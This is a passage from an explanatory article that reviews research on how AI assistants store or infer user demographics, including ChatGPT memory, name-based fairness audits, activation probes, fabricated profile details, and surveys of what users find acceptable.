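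Most preferences about style fail the test. In the PRISM-X example, the man's retirement matters if he asks about his pension, but no adviser could defend giving him longer or more formal answers on that basis. Even if older people prefer such answers on average, he may not, and the developer would do better to let him say how he wants answers written.

The test also suggests a better audit, which would include some questions where the attribute should change the answer and some where it shouldn't. A model would have to change its answers correctly on the first kind and keep them the same on the second, so it could no longer get a perfect score by ignoring the attribute. For questions of style, where no expert can supply the right answer, researchers would still have to ask the users.

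## Profiles that assistants infer, and what users accept

In most of the studies so far, researchers gave the model a list of attributes, but real users seldom state attributes such as their age, gender and education when they ask a chatbot a question. An assistant that adapts to these attributes has to find them in the user's settings or earlier conversations, or guess them.

### What ChatGPT stores about its users

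ChatGPT users can describe themselves, or say how they want the model to respond, in a text field called custom instructions. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, a help page from 2026, describes two settings for ChatGPT's memory. The first, saved memories, covers details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as a name, a favourite colour or dietary preferences. The second lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, so a user who once mentioned liking Thai food might get a Thai suggestion for lunch.

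Since April 2025, a background process called "dreaming" has picked out useful information from users' past ChatGPT conversations, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI reports that factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. ChatGPT can still draw the wrong conclusions from facts it recalls correctly.

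Custom instructions and memories are free text, so they can contain a user's age, gender or ethnicity, though none of the help page's examples does. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, notes that custom instructions may directly or indirectly reveal a user's religion, sexual orientation, age or disability. The most common memory was the user's name, which ChatGPT had access to in about 15 per cent of chats at the time. Many names suggest a gender, and some suggest an ethnic background, so ChatGPT can receive demographic cues even from users who have never described themselves.

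Users may need several steps to remove this information, because deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory created from it. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps for other copies. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* also describes temporary chats, which do not use memory.

### Testing ChatGPT with different names

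Eloundou and colleagues tested whether a stored name changes ChatGPT's answers. They used 1.1 million English messages that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent to start conversations in late 2023 and early January 2024. Six OpenAI models answered such messages as if the user had a typically female or male name. Other comparisons used names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. The models received the name through custom instructions or memory.

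GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers to the same message without being shown which name had produced each answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which answer would go to the woman and which to the man. For example, when a request for project ideas mentioned "ECE", the models sometimes interpreted it as early childhood education and sometimes as an engineering subject. Suggesting teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man could count as a harmful stereotype.

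Such a pair can also arise by chance. If women and men each received the teaching answer half of the time, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it. The researchers therefore calculated

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

which is zero in this case, because the name made no difference.

For every model, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 per cent in a random sample of chats. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2 per cent when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly with the gender or race suggested by the user's name. However, its stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions.

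This audit used real messages, which makes it more realistic than most. But it covered only the first answer in each conversation, and it counted only differences that GPT-4o rated as harmful. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with people's ratings for gender (0.86) but poorly for comparisons between Hispanic and white names (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

Names are also a weaker cue than explicit statements, as Weeber and colleagues found, so the low rates don't show how ChatGPT would treat a user whose saved memories include "I am a 60-year-old woman". OpenAI has since replaced all six models. Tonneau and colleagues later tested GPT-5.2 with different names, but only on questions about health, pay and the law.

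### Reading the user's group from the model's internal activity

A model may also infer traits of a user who has given no name. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such inferences inside a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each layer represents a token as a list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers added the sentence "I think the age of this user is" after a user's message and recorded the numbers for the added sentence's last token. They did the same for gender, education and socioeconomic status.

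They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate the probability that the user belongs to a given category:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability, as in preference fine-tuning. The training data were thousands of conversations in which GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 played a user from a known category. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time on similar conversations that were not in the training data.

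The probes were less accurate with real users. Chen and colleagues had 19 people ask the model for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. But all 19 participants had degrees, and at least 17 of them were between 18 and 34. Guessing "woman, aged 18 to 64, college-educated" for everyone would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time on average. That guess relies on knowing who took part, but its accuracy means that little can be concluded from the 78 per cent. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for the eight men and 58.6 per cent for the eleven women.

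A model's activity can contain this information without the model using it. To test whether the model did use it, the researchers changed the activity while the model was answering, pushing it towards one category or another. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers and matched them to the right categories for at least 93 per cent of questions. In one case, the model had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but said there were no direct flights after the researchers pushed it towards low socioeconomic status.

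The experiment shows that these internal patterns can affect answers. But the researchers set the patterns to a strength that had worked well on a few other questions, so the results don't show how much the model's own impressions, which may be weaker, affect answers in an ordinary conversation.

### When hobbies suggest a group

Another problem with the role-played conversations is that a model told to play a woman may talk about stereotypically female subjects, so a probe trained on them may partly detect stereotypes. To separate stereotypes from stated identity, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, trained their probes only on introductions that either stated the user's group, such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", or gave no information about it. They then built 14,000 conversations from templates. After the introduction, the simulated user made six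 requests involving food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people or beer for men.

The hints strongly affected some models even when the user hadn't stated a group. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 per cent. OLMo 2 7B, the third model, was less affected.

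Direct questions such as "What is my race?" rarely revealed these associations, with the models naming the stereotyped group at most 2 per cent of the time. Indirect requests sometimes did. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about a festival "from my culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop. Direct questions, which Tonneau and colleagues also used to check whether models had recognised a user's race, can therefore miss associations that still affect a model's answers.

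When users stated a group at the start, the models were less likely to follow the hints, but sometimes still did. When users stated one gender and then discussed subjects associated with another, the Llama probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time. Gemma's answers to indirect requests were also more likely to mention the wrong gender, by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points depending on the genders involved.

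Six stereotypical requests in a row are a stronger hint than most users would give, and all three models are small. The probes may also be unreliable in long conversations, because they were trained only on introductions. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma tended to classify users as children, although nothing suggested this.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the assumptions by changing the models' internal activity. Pushing the activity towards the user's stated group worked well. When the user hadn't stated a group, the researchers pushed the activity towards "no information", but the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect requests. Developers may therefore find it easier to correct a wrong assumption than to stop a model from making one.

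### Details that users never gave

Models also make up details about individuals. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how often 12 models did this, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the models three facts about each of 150 invented users. One user had taught a pupil to tie their shoes, knitted a scarf for his girlfriend and lifted 500 pounds. The models had to write a dating profile, plan a weekend, write a letter of recommendation, choose a birthday present, describe the user's home or say what stressed the user most.

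Claude Opus 4.7 extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four categories. A claim could restate a fact, follow from one by a single common-sense step, rely on a stereotype about a group or occupation, or have no basis at all. The main measure was

unsupported share = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

The share of claims that were unsupported ranged from 35 to 49 per cent across the models and averaged 41.6 per cent. About three quarters of these were fabrications and a quarter were stereotypes. A human annotator who checked 400 claims agreed with Claude 95 per cent of the time on whether they were supported.

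The tasks account for much of the high rate. The share was highest for descriptions of the user's home, at 57.8 per cent, but the prompt had asked what the model *thought* the home looked like, which invites a guess. The share was 27 per cent for choosing a present, which is closer to ordinary use. The models mostly kept to the evidence when the researchers instead asked them to list what they could reasonably infer from the three facts, and the same judge found fault with only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of those claims.

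A third of the users fitted the stereotype of their job, such as a female nurse who likes yoga. Another third defied it, and the rest were neutral. Defying the stereotype led to fewer unsupported claims:

| Type of user | Stereotyped claims | Fabricated claims | All unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the stereotype | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| Defies the stereotype | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |

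All 12 models made fewer unsupported claims about users who defied the stereotype than about those who fitted it. The models were given only three facts about each user, so the difference must come from those facts. A primary-school teacher who knits and lifts weights does not fit the standard picture of a teacher and gives a model more distinctive material to write about. The models made almost as many unsupported claims about neutral users as about stereotypical ones, which suggests that unusual facts reduced such claims more than stereotypical facts increased them.

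The measure shows whether a claim had support, not whether it was true, so this result doesn't mean that unusual users received more accurate profiles. A stereotyped guess may happen to be right about the nurse but is more likely to be wrong about someone who defies the stereotype.

An unsupported guess can do more harm if the assistant saves and reuses it. In a small pilot, Sun and colleagues had the models update a memory over eight rounds of conversation with each of two invented users. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time. The instructions to keep entries unless a new message directly contradicted them contributed to the growth. With only two users, the pilot can show that such errors occur but not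 how common they are.

### Profiles built from real conversations

Researchers can easily check what a model was told about an invented user, but real users ask for help on behalf of other people, invent characters and change the subject. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, compared real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with synthetic ones from three personalisation datasets. Llama 3.3 70B extracted lasting attributes of each user, such as "user is a Java developer". Three annotators judged 1,983 of these attributes, covering 77 users, and found an additional 22 per cent of those from real conversations doubtful or wrong, compared with those from synthetic ones.

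GPT-5.4 sorted the annotators' reasons for doubt. In just over half of the cases, the model inferring the profile had generalised too far, for instance by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In 16 per cent, it had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, it recorded the letter's five years of marketing experience as the user's own. A demographic profile could be wrong for the same reason if someone asked a question for an elderly parent and the assistant saved the parent's age as the user's.

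The annotators agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.31), so the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers also identified users by internet address, which several people may share. Many of the errors were easy to fix, however. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful attributes, which the original model then revised or removed. In a trial with 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 to over 90 per cent.

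An attribute may be accurate but irrelevant to the user's question. Three annotators and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each of 3,969 attributes should affect the answer to a particular prompt. The annotators each marked about 20 per cent as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 per cent. By the annotators' majority vote, more than 60 per cent of the attributes that each model marked as relevant were irrelevant. An untrained version of Qwen3 4B, a smaller model, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

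Developers therefore can't assume that a model will ignore irrelevant parts of a user description. Nor can they rely on a second model to check the first, since the models agreed with one another more than with people. Training on human judgments helped more, raising the share of Qwen3 4B's selections that people also considered relevant from 27 to 61 per cent.

Finally, the five larger models wrote answers using only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. People compared these with generic answers and rated 45.4 per cent of them better and 54.6 per cent equal or worse. On average, answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly better with personalisation, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were slightly worse. The raters were not the users whose attributes the models had used, so they could judge whether an answer seemed suitable but not whether that user would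 like it. In PRISM-X, where users judged the answers themselves, the prompted answers did no better than generic ones.

These attributes covered everything from programming languages to formatting preferences, and the study does not report results for demographics separately.

### What users find acceptable

Some users may not want an assistant to use their demographics even if it does so accurately. After the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked all 530 participants about six ways of personalising a model. For each, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that it would make the AI more useful, that it would leave them in control, and that they would be comfortable with it.

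The researchers call a method active if the user deliberately gives feedback or instructions, and passive if the system works without such input. Active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. They classed demographics as passive, but the passive average also includes a method that tracks facial expressions and eye movements with a camera. The scores for each method, calculated from the regressions in the paper's appendix, show that participants viewed demographics more favourably than the passive average suggests:

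| What the model would use | Useful | In control | Comfortable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote (active) | 76.9 | 73.6 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| The user's ratings of answers (active) | 73.7 | 69.6 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| Full chat history (passive) | 71.3 | 58.3 | 62.3 | 64.0 |
| Demographics (passive) | 63.9 | 58.0 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Psychological characteristics (passive) | 55.7 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 49.7 |
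| Physical reactions on camera (passive) | 41.5 | 33.9 | 32.1 | 35.8 |

Demographics scored 60.7, above the midpoint of the scale but about 15 points below written instructions. Participants expected demographics to be less useful than their chat history, but felt about equally in control with both. This ranking broadly matches the evidence on accuracy, in which people's own statements and past answers usually predicted their judgments better than their demographics did.

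The survey described the demographic method as a model that "receives and adapts to" information such as age, gender or education. It didn't specify whether the user would provide this information or the system would infer it. Someone might be happy to enter their age in a form but object to a model guessing it from their hobbies, so 60.7 may overstate how acceptable inferred demographics are. Participants had also given their demographics to the researchers, and people who decline such studies may be more protective of their data.

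Interest in personalisation seems to have grown. The share of participants whose written instructions asked for guidance suited to the individual rose from 42.2 per cent in 2023 to 49.8 per cent in 2025.

Chen and colleagues' participants, by contrast, reacted to guesses about themselves. A dashboard beside the chat showed what the probes had inferred, and users could correct it. Five of the 19 said seeing these inferences was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy. Participants nevertheless strongly wanted to see the profile (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to be able to change it (6.0). One man who had never mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses. He would have welcomed advice for men, but the model had wrongly guessed that he was a woman.

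Correcting the profile did not always reassure people. Three participants found that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male, and one woman said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer didn't match her own profile. Another participant said that a person with little money might be uncomfortable entering that fact by hand. The group was small and highly educated, so these reactions illustrate what users may feel but can't show how common those feelings are.
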